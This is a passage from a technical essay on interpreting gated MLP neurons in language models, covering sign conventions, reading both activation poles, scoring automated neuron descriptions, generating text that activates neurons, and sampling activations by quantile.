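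The last column of the table is a rough prediction, from the weights alone, of the ratio between the sizes of the largest positive and negative activations. Suppose w_gate and w_in both have length 1 and the inputs are spread evenly in all directions. The range of an input's dot product with a fixed vector then depends only on that vector's length. The squared length of w_gate + w_in is 2 + 2c, and that of w_gate − w_in is 2 − 2c. The activation depends on the squares of the input's dot products with these two vectors, so the ratio should be (1 + c) / (1 − c). There are no negative activations when the input vectors are identical (c = 1), equally large positive and negative extremes when they are perpendicular (c = 0), and no positive activations when they are opposite (c = −1).

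The formula correctly predicts the stronger pole for four of the neurons, though it puts three of the ratios at only about half their real size. It fails for the other two. Neuron 29.4180 should have equal poles because its input vectors are almost perpendicular, but its positive extreme is six times the negative one. This is probably due to double checking, in which both vectors respond, in different ways, to the expectation of a word like "here" or "therein". Places where such a word may follow are common in English text and raise both values together, while few texts, apparently, raise one value and strongly lower the other. The weights therefore allow for two equal poles, but the text the model reads produces much stronger activations at the positive one.

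The formula predicts that neuron 31.9634's negative extreme should be six times its positive one, but the negative extreme is the smaller of the two. The formula assumes that inputs are evenly spread, in which case the combination that produces the larger extreme would occur on about 12 per cent of tokens. In the GLUScope data, Gerstner and Schütze found it on 67.7 per cent. The vectors that reach this neuron must therefore be skewed in one direction, perhaps because those in the last layer share a large common component.

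Six neurons are a small sample. Gerstner and Schütze picked them from about half a per cent of the model because they had sharp output vectors, and did not test the pattern systematically on other neurons.

The way the neurons were selected may even have helped create the pattern. Gurnee and colleagues had defined "prediction" and "suppression" neurons as those with lopsided output vectors, in which a few tokens stand out, nearly all on the same side. Adding such a vector promotes a recognisable set of words, while subtracting it promotes nothing in particular. Neurons chosen this way are more likely than most to have one clear pole and one obscure one. A fairer test would include "partition" neurons, whose output vectors promote one set of tokens and suppress another.

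### Neuron 31.9634 and the word "again"

The neuron that fits the formula worst is also the one whose best examples are easiest to miss. Gerstner and Schütze's two accounts of it differ by a reversal of w_in and w_out, which is harmless because

Swish(x_gate) × (−x_in) × (−w_out) = Swish(x_gate) × x_in × w_out.

The same trick doesn't work with w_gate, because Swish(−3) is not −Swish(3). The account below uses GLUScope's signs. With these signs, the largest positive and negative activations are 3.48 and −5.12, w_out is close to the vector for "again", and w_gate and w_in both point roughly away from that vector.

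No sign convention can ensure that a neuron's largest positive activations are the interpretable ones. For example, if we reversed the signs whenever w_gate · w_in is negative, neuron 29.4180 would have its clear examples at −14.41, because the cosine between its two weight vectors is −0.03.

Gerstner and Schütze expected the gate and linear values of neuron 31.9634 to usually have the same sign, based on the neuron's weights. They then looked at each of the four sign combinations separately.

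| Gate value | Linear value | What the neuron does | Most extreme activation | What the examples have in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Adds "again" | 3.48 | Nothing obvious |
| Positive | Negative | Subtracts "again" | −5.12 | Next word is often "meanwhile", "instead" or "later" |
| Negative | Positive | Subtracts "again" | Smaller than −5.12 in size | Nothing obvious |
| Negative | Negative | Adds "again" | 1.58 | "Again" comes next, or plausibly could |

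The strongest positive activation is on "door", in a passage about a doorjamb, and the next strongest is on the last syllable of "volcanoes". Neither example suggests that the neuron has anything to do with "again".

The second row covers 67.7 per cent of tokens, and its pattern makes sense only if you know the neuron's output vector. The activation of −5.12 is on a full stop, and the next word is "Meanwhile". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that "again" is similar enough to "meanwhile" and "instead" to be a rival prediction, and that the neuron removes that prediction.

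The last row has the clearest examples. The gate and linear values are both negative on 17.34 per cent of tokens, and many of the largest activations among these fall on words such as "once", where "again" may follow. The model already ranks "again" highly there, and the neuron raises its score further. An activation of 1.58 requires a linear value of at least 5.7 in size, because Swish of a negative gate value is never larger than 0.28 in size. The gate value has to be only mildly negative. At −10 the neuron would add almost nothing, so the boost fades where the gate vector signals "again" most strongly.

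Ranking all positive activations together would put "door" and "volcanoes" at the top and "once" far below. Gerstner and Schütze say that a tool recording only the largest positive and negative activations would have missed the "again" examples, which they found because GLUScope keeps a list for each combination. Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only large activations, but informal checks led them to believe that small ones can be just as interpretable.

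The evidence for this reading of the neuron is still limited to matching examples with weights, and Gerstner and Schütze describe their interpretations as possible. A simple test would be to set this neuron's closed-gate activations to zero and measure the probability of "again" after "once".

### Why a pole may look meaningless

When the examples at one pole have no visible theme, at least four explanations are possible, and they call for different responses.

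One pole may be hard to interpret because the model hardly uses it. Training shapes a neuron through the texts on which it has an effect, so a pole that rarely produces more than small activations may never have acquired a function. The small negative extremes of neurons 28.4737 and 29.10900 would fit this explanation. But it is unlikely to hold for gated neurons in general, because transcoders often learn a separate feature for each sign.

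Another possible explanation is interference from unrelated concepts, which superposition would make unavoidable. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine of only about 0.016, but a search over millions of tokens picks out the most extreme coincidence. Gerstner and Schütze think this may be why neuron 31.9634 activates on "door". On their account, the residual stream happens to point away from "again" for reasons unrelated to the word, and the neuron corrects the error by adding "again" back. If they are right, the pole has a function, but looking for a theme in the texts would not reveal it.

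The activation on "door" may instead be an error that does too little harm for training to remove. Weights raise the same uncertainty. An article in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online journal of interpretability research, analyzes a one-layer model's prediction of a single word and leaves it unclear which weights are useful and which are noise that does little harm. Removing the activation on "door" and checking whether predictions get worse can show whether it is useful, which reading more examples can't.

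A third explanation is that the output vector may be useful in only one direction. Suppose "review" has a probability of 0.1 per cent as the next word. Adding 5 to its score raises the probability to about 13 per cent, while subtracting 5 lowers it to less than 0.001 per cent and barely changes the other words' probabilities. Lowering a word's score matters only where the model might otherwise have predicted that word. If "review" had a probability of 60 per cent, subtracting 5 would cut it to 1 per cent.

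When a list is weak, it therefore helps to look for places where the subtracted word is plausible. Some of the obscure examples make more sense this way. Neuron 28.4737 has its largest negative activation on "this" in "The answer's at the bottom of this post", where "review" could easily have followed. In "Seek to understand them more fully", neuron 28.9766 suppresses "well", which often goes with "understand". It's easy to find an explanation that fits a single example, but this one can be tested. If it is right, other strong negative activations of the same neurons should also fall where "review" or "well" would have been a reasonable guess.

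When both directions of a neuron's output vector are meaningful, negative activations, which subtract the vector, are as informative as positive ones. Neuron 30.5372 promotes "natural" in one direction and forms of "institute" in the other. Gerstner and Schütze found that it activates on "Massachusetts", where it promotes "Institute", presumably because of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Judging by the neuron's weights, this activation is negative.

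Finally, the search may have been too small to include the text that really triggers this pole. A larger sample helps to distinguish this from interference. If the most extreme activation grows only slightly in magnitude and the new examples are as miscellaneous as the old ones, interference becomes more likely.

### Which lists to read

For an ungated neuron, only the list of positive activations is worth reading, unless the distribution of the neuron's inputs is far from normal. In that case, the negative side is worth studying too, but comparing slightly and strongly negative inputs is more informative than looking at the most extreme activations.

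For a gated neuron:

1. Start with the two open-gate lists, and read the one with the larger extreme first, whichever sign it has.
2. Read the other open-gate list next to the tokens that the neuron suppresses at that pole, and check whether those tokens would have been plausible in each passage.
3. Read a closed-gate list if its combination covers more than about 1 per cent of the tokens, which is 200,000 in a search of 20 million. This will often be the case for neurons whose w_in and w_out point in similar directions, because Gerstner and Schütze found that their gates tend to be open less often.
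4. If the search kept only the highest and lowest activations, find passages in which the word that w_out most favours comes next, and look up the neuron's gate value, linear value and activation just before it. For neuron 31.9634, a few dozen sentences containing "once again" would have been enough to expose the behaviour that the extremes hide.

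## Writing a description from the examples and testing it

A description is a guess, based on a few dozen passages, about how the neuron responds to any text. It takes a few minutes to write and longer to check, and most tests in use are easier to pass than they look.

### Reading the examples

This order works well for one pole of a neuron:

1. Look at the tokens with the extreme activations on their own. If they are all the same word, or share a few letters, the description may need nothing else.
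2. Read the text before each token and look for what the passages share.
3. Read the tokens that follow, and ask which word a good predictor would have expected there.
4. Write a description that says which tokens should have a large activation.
5. Compare it with the tokens that w_out promotes at this pole.
6. Look for examples that break it, first in the list and then in new text.

Readers tend to skip the third step, because the neuron has no access to the next token. Take an invented neuron with these top examples:

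| Text before the token | Token | Next word |
|---|---|---|
| "It would be cheaper. On the" | "other" | "hand" |
| "The neighbours were happy to lend a" | "helping" | "hand" |
| "At sixteen he found work as a" | "farm" | "hand" |
| "By midnight the party had got out" | "of" | "hand" |

The last column shows that the neuron has one function, predicting "hand". Someone who reads only as far as the token will probably call the neuron polysemantic, because they will find a contrast, an offer of help, a farm and a preposition.

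If another text has the same words up to "On the other" but continues with "side", the activation on "other" is the same, so that text is not evidence against the description. A low activation after "She reached out and shook his", where "hand" is very likely, would count against it, as would a high activation where nobody would expect "hand".

A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that Choi and colleagues label "West/East coast" is good practice for the last step. Its most negative examples mention Portland, Puget Sound, the Strait of Juan de Fuca and a town in Washington State. Its most positive examples include a list of beers "from the east coast" and a timestamp with the offset −0500, which is New York's time zone in winter. "The East Coast" seems to fit these but not the remaining positive example, which is about skiing in the eastern Sierra, in California. Perhaps the positive pole responds to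 "east" in general. It would help to test the neuron on sentences about eastern Germany, which is not on the East Coast, and on sentences about Boston that don't use the word "east".

It also helps to find out which earlier words matter. In *Fluent Dreaming for Language Models*, Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar (2024) try 32 replacements for each token of a prompt and record how far the activation falls. The neuron depends on that exact token if even the best replacement lowers the activation a lot, but any of several words will work if only the worst replacements do. Of three neurons in Pythia-12B, an ungated model, the one in layer 2 depended on tokens near the end of the prompt, while those in layers 12 and 17 depended on earlier context.

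### Checking the description against the output vector

The text that activates a neuron can mislead when read alone. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes neuron 2760 in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which adds "John" to the residual stream both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. The two prompts have almost nothing in common except the answer. A model wrote the neuron's description in Choi and colleagues' database from activating text alone, and that description never mentions John.

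The sign of the activation also matters here. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so in practice the neuron subtracts w_out. This promotes the tokens that w_out suppresses, including "John". The relevant comparison is therefore between the negative examples and these tokens, not between the positive examples and the tokens that w_out promotes.

Shone and Dunlap read output vectors with the J-lens, which turns a vector in the residual stream into a ranked list of tokens. A simpler method is to compare the output vector with the model's vocabulary vectors. This is most reliable in later layers, where the residual stream is already close to the form from which the model computes its predictions. A meaningless list of tokens from this comparison in an early layer is therefore weak evidence against a description.

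A polysemantic neuron can promote tokens that are as mixed as its top examples. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) introduces ROTATE, a method meant to separate these tokens using only the weights. ROTATE starts from one of the neuron's weight vectors and searches for a nearby vector that sharply singles out a few tokens from the rest of the vocabulary. It then blocks those tokens and searches again, 50 times in all. Each resulting vector is called a "vocabulary channel", and a language model describes it from its top 50 tokens and from activating passages in a 2-million-token sample of the Pile.

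Avrahamy and colleagues combined the channel descriptions into a description of the whole neuron. In head-to-head comparisons on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B, these descriptions won two to three times as often as descriptions from top-activating texts in the style of Choi and colleagues. They also beat a method that shows the describing model both the activating texts and the neuron's promoted tokens. So showing the tokens to a describing model isn't always enough, and they may need to be sorted into groups first. The comparisons covered 100 random neurons from each of two layers per model. Avrahamy and colleagues chose those layers because their weights line up well with the vocabulary.

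### Descriptions written by a language model

Choi and colleagues' human annotator spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron, reading one pole. At that rate, both poles of every neuron in OLMo-7B would take one person about 21 years of full-time work. Bills and colleagues at OpenAI handed the job to GPT-4 in 2023, in the GPT-2 study mentioned earlier, and most later methods follow the same steps:

1. An *explainer* model receives the neuron's top texts, with each token's activation rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and writes a description.
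2. A *simulator* model receives the description and some texts without their activations. It predicts a number from 0 to 10 for every token.
3. A program computes the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations. This is the description's score.

In the original version, GPT-4 both explained the neurons and simulated them. The simulator gave a probability to each number from 0 to 10, and the prediction was the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. If it put 50 per cent on 0, 20 per cent on 6 and 30 per cent on 8, the prediction was 0 + 1.2 + 2.4 = 3.6.

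The score in the third step is the Pearson correlation. With a for the actual activations and s for the simulated ones,

r = Σ(a − mean of a)(s − mean of s) / √(Σ(a − mean of a)² × Σ(s − mean of s)²)

which is 1 if the two rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they have no linear relation. Suppose a neuron responds to a resigned "Oh", and the test consists of the texts "Oh, well" and "Oh no!". The numbers are invented.

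| Token | Actual activation | Simulated from "the word 'Oh'" | Simulated from "'Oh' expressing resignation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oh" | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| "," | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "well" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Oh" | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| "no" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "!" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.77** | **0.99** |

All three columns have a mean of 2. For the first description, the numerator is 42 and the two sums of squares are 62 and 48, so r = 42 / √(62 × 48) = 0.77. The more precise description scores higher, as it should, but only because the test includes "Oh no!". Without that text, "the word 'Oh'" also scores 0.99. Adding a thousand tokens of unrelated text to the full test, with every value at zero, raises the first description's score from 0.77 to 0.84, although the description hasn't improved.

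The correlation also ignores scale. A simulator that predicts exactly half of every activation gets a perfect score.

Bills and colleagues' descriptions of GPT-2 neurons scored only 0.151 on average. This low score contributed to neurons' reputation for being uninterpretable, but it depends on the explainer and the simulator as well as the neurons.

### What Choi and colleagues changed

Choi and colleagues applied the same scheme to all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They wrote and scored a separate description for each pole from its own list of top examples. A neuron like the coast one therefore gets two descriptions, each of which only has to cover one pole's examples.

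They found that the explainer did better when the prompt marked the strongly activating tokens instead of pairing every token with a number. Their largest gain came from writing many descriptions and keeping the best. For the final database, a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o-mini wrote 25 candidates for each pole, each from a different selection of 10 to 20 top examples. A fine-tuned Llama model then used each candidate to simulate the neuron's activations on 25 texts from a separate part of the data, 20 of them top examples and 5 random.

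The candidates can vary widely, as they do for neuron L31/N8883. Its positive examples include an all-caps notice to shareholders, a bug report, a Russian passage about datasets and an Italian one about black holes.

| Candidate description (shortened) | Score |
|---|---|
| Specific terms related to technical information | 0.01 |
| Specific delimited terms, often technical | 0.04 |
| Stability, reliability or the quality of something | 0.08 |
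| Tokens with certain capital letters, such as "A" and "B" | 0.28 |
| Word fragments such as "ab", "stab", "LAB" and "НАБ" | 0.86 |

The passages contain the words "ABLE", "NOTABUG", "stabilito" and "наборов". All four words contain the letters "ab", in either the Latin or the Cyrillic alphabet, and the subjects of the passages are irrelevant. The third candidate description looks as if its writer noticed "stab" and took it for the beginning of "stable". A person in a hurry could easily make the same mistake, which is a reason to look first at the tokens without their context.

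On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert was one of the researchers and could revise each description after seeing its score. The setup still gave the machine an advantage, because it had 25 attempts to the expert's three or so and the simulator had been trained on descriptions in the machine's style. When an ordinary prompted model was the simulator, the same descriptions averaged 0.38 and 0.34. Changing the simulator therefore affected the scores much more than changing who wrote the descriptions, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which simulator produced it.

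The whole database cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may not fit weaker activations, because four-fifths of the scored texts are top examples. They also note that a fine-tuned simulator can learn links between wording and activations that mean nothing to a human reader, and then score descriptions highly for using that wording. When using the database, they found "bible" neurons that were active on text with nothing biblical in it.

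Newer prompts give the explainer more information. The prompt in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026), which is for sparse autoencoder features but would suit neurons equally well, contains the five strongest examples and five random ones from all the text that activates the feature, with a note to the explainer that the random set "guards against over-fitting to the most extreme cases". It also lists the ten most promoted and ten most suppressed tokens and gives the layer number, so the explainer can compare the feature's input with its output as a careful human reader would.

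### Stricter tests

An overly broad description of a real feature can also get a high correlation. The research group EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". A simulator given the description "the word 'stop'" will mark every "stop" in the test and can still achieve a high correlation. Simulation scoring rewards recall (covering the tokens that activate the feature) far more than precision (leaving out those that don't).

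In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) treated a description as the claim that a neuron activates on *all and only* the texts that refer to a certain concept. A neuron described as "days of the week" should activate on Thursdays as well as Mondays, but not on January. They applied this standard to GPT-4's descriptions of neurons in GPT-2 XL and found high error rates even among the descriptions given the highest confidence by the original method.

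Their second test was whether changing a neuron's activation changes what the model does with the concept in the neuron's description, as it should if the neuron carries that concept. For example, giving a "days of the week" neuron the activation it has on a sentence about Friday should make the model treat a sentence about Monday a little more as if it were about Friday. The descriptions predicted such effects poorly or not at all.

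The first result is more damaging than the second. A neuron may respond to days of the week exactly as described and still have little effect when changed alone, because many other neurons carry the same information. Shone and Dunlap report that one usually has to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong. But a description is meant to identify which texts activate the neuron, so it fails if it gets those wrong. Huang and colleagues ended by asking whether natural language is a good medium for explanations and whether neurons are the right thing to explain. Their evidence can't settle either question because it came from one-off descriptions by an early model.

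Avrahamy and colleagues used a milder version of the first test on their vocabulary channels. A language model wrote 40 texts that fit a channel's description and 40 neutral ones. The channel passed if the neuron's average peak activation was significantly higher on the first set. Between 46 and 71 per cent of channels passed, depending on the model and layer, compared with 33 to 49 per cent for sparse autoencoder features matched to the same neurons. Random directions passed 17 to 25 per cent of the time. A description can pass this test even if it is much too broad, since the two averages only have to differ. The failure rates are therefore disappointing, at nearly a third in the best layer and more than half in the worst, even though the method does better than the alternatives in direct comparisons.

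The metrics used to score descriptions also need testing, and *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* proposes two sanity checks for them. A researcher can also run an informal check by making a good description too broad, for example by changing "'stop' after 'don't' or 'won't'" to "the word 'stop'", and scoring both versions. If the scores are nearly the same, the test texts contain too few ordinary uses of "stop", and a high score on them is little evidence that a description is precise.

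### Detecting and simulating activations

The best recent results for neurons come from Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the Goodfire work that also removed weak activations. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model with SwiGLU neurons. AI agents wrote the descriptions after running experiments on the neurons, rather than relying only on a fixed list of examples. Three of the tests measured whether another model could use the description to predict, imitate or trigger the neuron.

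In the detection test, a judge model read a neuron's description and decided whether the neuron would activate in a given passage. It was right 95 per cent of the time when the passages that didn't activate the neuron were random text. The descriptions therefore contain real information, but random text is easy to rule out. If a neuron responds to "stop" only in "don't stop", a broader description that mentions only the word "stop" would do just as well, because most random passages don't contain the word at all.

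Tests on random text also make it easy to miss how much false alarms matter. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is wrong on 5 per cent of passages of either kind. Among a million passages, it would correctly pick out 950 of the 1,000 active ones and wrongly pick out 49,950 others, so fewer than 2 per cent of its choices would be right. The real proportion could be far higher, because the judge may make most of its mistakes on the active passages, but we can't work it out from an accuracy of 95 per cent alone.

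*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a harder contrast. Its judge receives a neuron's description and ten passages with the activating tokens marked. Five of the passages strongly activated that neuron, and the other five strongly activated other neurons. The judge must pick the right five, which a random guess would do once in 252 attempts. Vague descriptions such as "specific technical terms" no longer help, because every passage has a marked token that activates some neuron. In a companion test, the task is reversed, and the judge must pick one neuron's description out of ten. Texts written to be near misses, with plenty of ordinary stops, would be the hardest contrast.

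The simulation test in Tigges and colleagues' work goes beyond correlation by measuring the effect on the model. First they removed a neuron's activations, which made the model's predictions worse. Then they substituted activations that a simulator had predicted from the description, token by token, and measured how much of the damage this undid. The simulated activations undid 73 per cent of what the best possible replacement could undo. If removing a neuron raised the prediction error by 0.010 and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008 of that, the simulated activations would undo about 0.0058.

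This test is harder to pass with a broad description, because a simulated activation on the wrong token adds w_out where it doesn't belong, and one of the wrong size adds too much or too little. The test is still easy in the range of activations it covers. The 73 per cent applies to strong activations, and Tigges and colleagues report that a neuron exerts most of its influence above the 97th percentile of its activations and below the 3rd. Descriptions may be much worse for the values between.

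In the last test, a model used the descriptions to write new text, which activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens, 500 times the size of GLUScope's sample. A description that makes this possible must identify something that activates the neuron. It can still be incomplete, because the writer doesn't have to try triggers that the description leaves out. If the invented "hand" neuron were described as responding to "the phrase 'on the other hand'", a writer could produce very strong examples without discovering the farm trigger.

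The gap between these results and Huang and colleagues' is partly due to progress, since agents that can run experiments should write better descriptions than GPT-4 did in one attempt. But the two teams also used different standards, and scoring 95 per cent against random text does not show that a description meets Huang and colleagues' "all and only" standard.

### Generating text instead of searching for it

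Researchers can also get around the limits of a corpus by generating new text to test a neuron. A program can do this even without a description, by adjusting a prompt until the neuron's activation is as high as possible. This is an old technique for image models, where it is often called dreaming. It is harder with text because tokens can only be replaced by other tokens, not changed by tiny amounts as pixels can, and because a prompt chosen only for activation is usually gibberish.

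Thompson and colleagues dealt with both problems in what they call fluent dreaming. Their program looks for a prompt with a high value of

activation − λ × (average surprise per token)

where surprise is the language model's own prediction error on the prompt (its cross-entropy). A prompt with an activation of 10 and an average surprise of 9 beats one with 8 and 5 when λ is 0.1, by 9.1 to 7.5. When λ is 1, it loses by 1 to 3. No single λ suits every neuron, so the program keeps eight prompts, each judged with a different λ between 0.1 and 10.

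The search starts from random prompts of 12 tokens. At each of 300 steps, it uses gradients to find the 512 most promising replacements at every position, makes 32 variants of each prompt, each with one token changed, and keeps the best prompt for each λ. Every 30 steps, it discards all but one prompt to avoid getting stuck.

Their main example is neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, which responds to phrases that introduce examples, such as "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". Dreaming showed that it also responds strongly to the misspelling "exmaple", and that doubled phrases such as "ie for example" activate it more than either phrase alone. A corpus search would rarely find these. The doubled phrases suggest that the neuron adds up evidence from several cues, which a list of ordinary examples, each with one cue, couldn't have shown.

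The method can fail without warning. In 60 runs on this neuron from different random starts, the highest activation ranged from 2.4 to 10.2. At activations below about 5, the neuron responds to many other things, so a single unlucky run would have led to an entirely different description. Dreaming also takes more computation for each additional neuron, whereas one pass through a corpus can collect examples for all of them. It therefore makes sense for a handful of neurons that someone already has reason to study. Gated neurons require separate runs for the highest and the lowest activation.

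A trained model can do the same work much faster. De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, took a copy of Qwen3.6-27B and trained it to write text that matches a given direction in the residual stream of the original model. They inserted the direction into the copy in place of a token. The copy first learned from pairs of directions and texts, and then from a reward,

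score = the highest cosine similarity, over the tokens of the text, between the direction and the original model's residual stream.

Anyone can score the result by running the text through the original model, so nobody has to judge it by eye. Writing 64 texts took less than 1 per cent of the computing time that Thompson and colleagues' program needed for the same direction.

A single generated text reached a similarity of 0.80 on directions taken from unseen text, and the best of 64 reached 0.87. The best passage in a search of 10 million tokens reached 0.60. In a similar comparison, each doubling of the corpus raised the search result by about 0.025. If that rate held, the corpus would have to double eight times, to about 2.6 billion tokens, for the search to match the single generated text.

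Generated texts also revealed what a direction stands for better than corpus passages did, at least when the concept was broad. De Schamphelaere and colleagues built directions for 334 known concepts and asked a judge to pick the right concept out of ten after reading eight texts. The judge was right for 96 per cent of the concepts when it read generated texts and 61 per cent when it read corpus passages. They also planted hidden triggers in the model. When the trigger was a word such as "Norway", it appeared in 69 per cent of the generated texts and 49 per cent of the corpus passages. When it was a three-digit code, it appeared in none of the generated texts and 5 per cent of the passages.

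The results for sparse autoencoder features are the most relevant to neurons, because researchers interpret both from top examples. Eight generated texts activated 89 per cent of the features, and activated 30 per cent of them more strongly than anything in the corpus did. No generated text activated about 6.5 per cent of the features. Yet an explainer that read the generated texts wrote worse descriptions than one that read passages from the corpus, possibly because the generated texts were less varied. Eight versions of the ideal trigger don't show the full range of text that activates a feature, whereas a corpus search also returns unusual examples that are useful.

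De Schamphelaere and colleagues didn't test their model on neurons. It could in principle write text for w_gate + w_in and w_gate − w_in, the directions of a gated neuron's two poles. Until someone tries this, generated text is best used after a search, to test a description that came from real passages on borderline cases.

### Neurons as detectors and steering vectors

Another way to test a description is to rely on it for a practical purpose. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, did this with neurons in open-weight models. They used either a Claude-based agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for a given purpose, based on the neurons' top-activating passages, their automated descriptions and the J-lens readings of their output vectors. They did no training and labelled no data.

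The first use was to detect harmful text by treating a neuron's activation as an alarm. The chosen neurons generally did better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are therefore most useful when a new kind of harm appears and nobody has collected examples yet.

This is a harder test of the input side than telling activating text from random text, because a harmful-text detector has to distinguish harmful text from harmless passages on the same subjects. A neuron whose top examples are all about making explosives may also activate on a chemistry lesson. Choosing neurons by their top examples alone wouldn't reveal that, and neither would a description based on those examples.

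The second use was steering, which means adding a vector to the residual stream to change how the model behaves. Shone and Dunlap describe an ordinary neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" because it adds its output vector only on text that activates it. In steering, the researcher chooses where to add the vector. The neurons' output vectors worked about as well as vectors from trained methods. Steering relies on the reading of w_out, including its sign. For example, to steer Llama towards "John" with neuron 2760 of layer 28, a researcher would have to subtract the vector.

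Neurons thus came closer to the trained alternatives in steering than in detection, probably because steering depends on getting one fixed direction right, which can be read from the weights, whereas a detector must classify every text it receives correctly. The experiment doesn't show how much the top passages contributed to either result, since the selection also used descriptions and output vectors. One could test this directly by choosing one set of neurons from the passages alone and another from the output vectors alone, then running both sets through the same two tests.

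## What the top examples leave out

A list of 16 top examples covers 16 tokens out of perhaps 20 million. The neuron's activation is close to zero on most of the others. When Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted the activations of one neuron in Gemma 3 4B, the plot had a sharp peak at zero and a long tail on either side. The top lists show only the tips of the two tails. The neuron is moderately active on many thousands of other tokens, which need not resemble the ones at the tips. If a neuron's strongest examples are all about the Titanic, its moderate ones might be about other ships, about films, or about unrelated topics.

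### Sampling by quantile

To find out what the top examples leave out, a researcher has to read passages that activate the neuron less strongly. Shabalin and Piotrowski did this by quantile sampling. They collected passages on which a neuron was active, sorted them by the neuron's highest activation in each, split the list into ten equal buckets, and drew one passage at random from each bucket. For comparison, they also took the ten highest passages, which is ordinary top sampling.

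One can also cut the range into intervals of equal width, which returns quite different examples. If one pole of a neuron has a million activations that follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, the highest would be about 14.4.

| | Ten buckets of equal size | Ten intervals of equal width |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0 to 0.11 (100,000 tokens) | 0 to 1.4 (763,000 tokens) |
| Highest | 2.3 to 14.4 (100,000 tokens) | 13 to 14.4 (about 2 tokens) |

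If each bucket holds the same number of tokens, nine in ten examples have an activation below 2.3, so the sample shows what usually activates the neuron. If the buckets instead cover activation intervals of equal width, half the examples come from the 750 strongest tokens, and the sample shows how the triggers change as the activation grows.

For a gated neuron, each pole needs its own sample:

1. During the search, save every neuron's activation on a random one in 1,000 tokens. For OLMo-7B and 20 million tokens, that gives 20,000 values per neuron and takes 14 gigabytes, compared with 14 terabytes for everything.
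2. Separate the positive activations from the negative ones. If the neuron is often active with its gate closed, separate all four sign combinations.
3. Choose a floor below which the neuron counts as inactive. Without one, most buckets will contain only tokens near zero.
4. Rank the remaining activations by size, ignoring the sign, and draw a few from each bucket.
5. Mix them with random passages and have someone judge, without seeing the activations, which ones fit the description written from the top examples. Record the share that fits in each bucket.

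The random sample will contain only about 20 tokens beyond a neuron's 99.9th percentile, while the top 16 all lie beyond the 99.9999th. To cover the range between them, the program can also keep a few random examples from each of several bands of activation. Once a band's list holds k examples, the m-th token in that band replaces a random one with probability k/m. This gives every token in the band the same chance of ending up in the list.

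Shabalin and Piotrowski count a neuron as active on a token only if its activation is among the k largest in its layer, where k is between 32 and 128. A layer of Gemma 3 4B has 10,240 neurons, so with k = 64 the average neuron is active on 0.6 per cent of tokens. Even the lowest of their ten buckets therefore contains activations that are strong compared with the neuron's usual ones.

It is also possible to start from a concept instead of an activation. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, points out that a neuron's response to a concept is a distribution over some population of texts, which the researcher has chosen. Wilam's method generates Python code in which a word such as "for" opens a loop, and other code in which the same word sits in a comment or a string. It then compares the neuron's average on the two sets, after restating each activation as

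z = (activation − ordinary mean) / ordinary spread

where the mean and spread come from ordinary code. For a neuron with a mean of 1 and a spread of 2, an activation of 5 becomes 2. If a neuron's top examples are all loops but its average hardly differs between the two sets, the description fits the extremes and little else.

### The early evidence against neurons

Much of the case against neurons goes back to *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), in which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic compared the neurons of a one-layer language model with the features of a sparse autoencoder. They knew that some neurons seemed to respond to one thing in their top examples but responded to several at lower activations, so they divided the activation range from zero to the maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from all of them.

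One of the researchers scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and features without knowing which units were neurons. The score combined the researcher's confidence in an explanation, how well the activations and promoted tokens fitted it, and how specific it was. Cammarata recalls in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the median neuron scored 0 out of a possible 14, meaning the researcher couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The median interval for a feature scored 12. One of the neurons responded to base64 strings (binary data written as text), but also to program code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses.

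OpenAI's results for GPT-2 were similar. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4's descriptions explained more than half of the variance for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 per cent. The post also reports that every serious attempt to interpret neurons in realistic models had found polysemantic neurons.

Both results come from models that are tiny or old by current standards, and a model with a single MLP layer has to do all its MLP computation in that layer. But the sampling in *Towards Monosemanticity* was stricter than in most later studies of neurons, and a neuron that doesn't fit a single interpretation across its whole activation range may still fit one on its top examples.

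Learned features also become less clear at weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues found that their interpretations of features fitted weaker activations less well than stronger ones. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a similar criticism of the Golden Gate Bridge feature in one of Anthropic's Claude models. The feature corresponds to the bridge at very high activations, but Anthropic's own automated method rated a typical text that activates it as irrelevant to the bridge. Any comparison of neurons with features therefore has to sample texts for both in the same way.

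### Sorting passages

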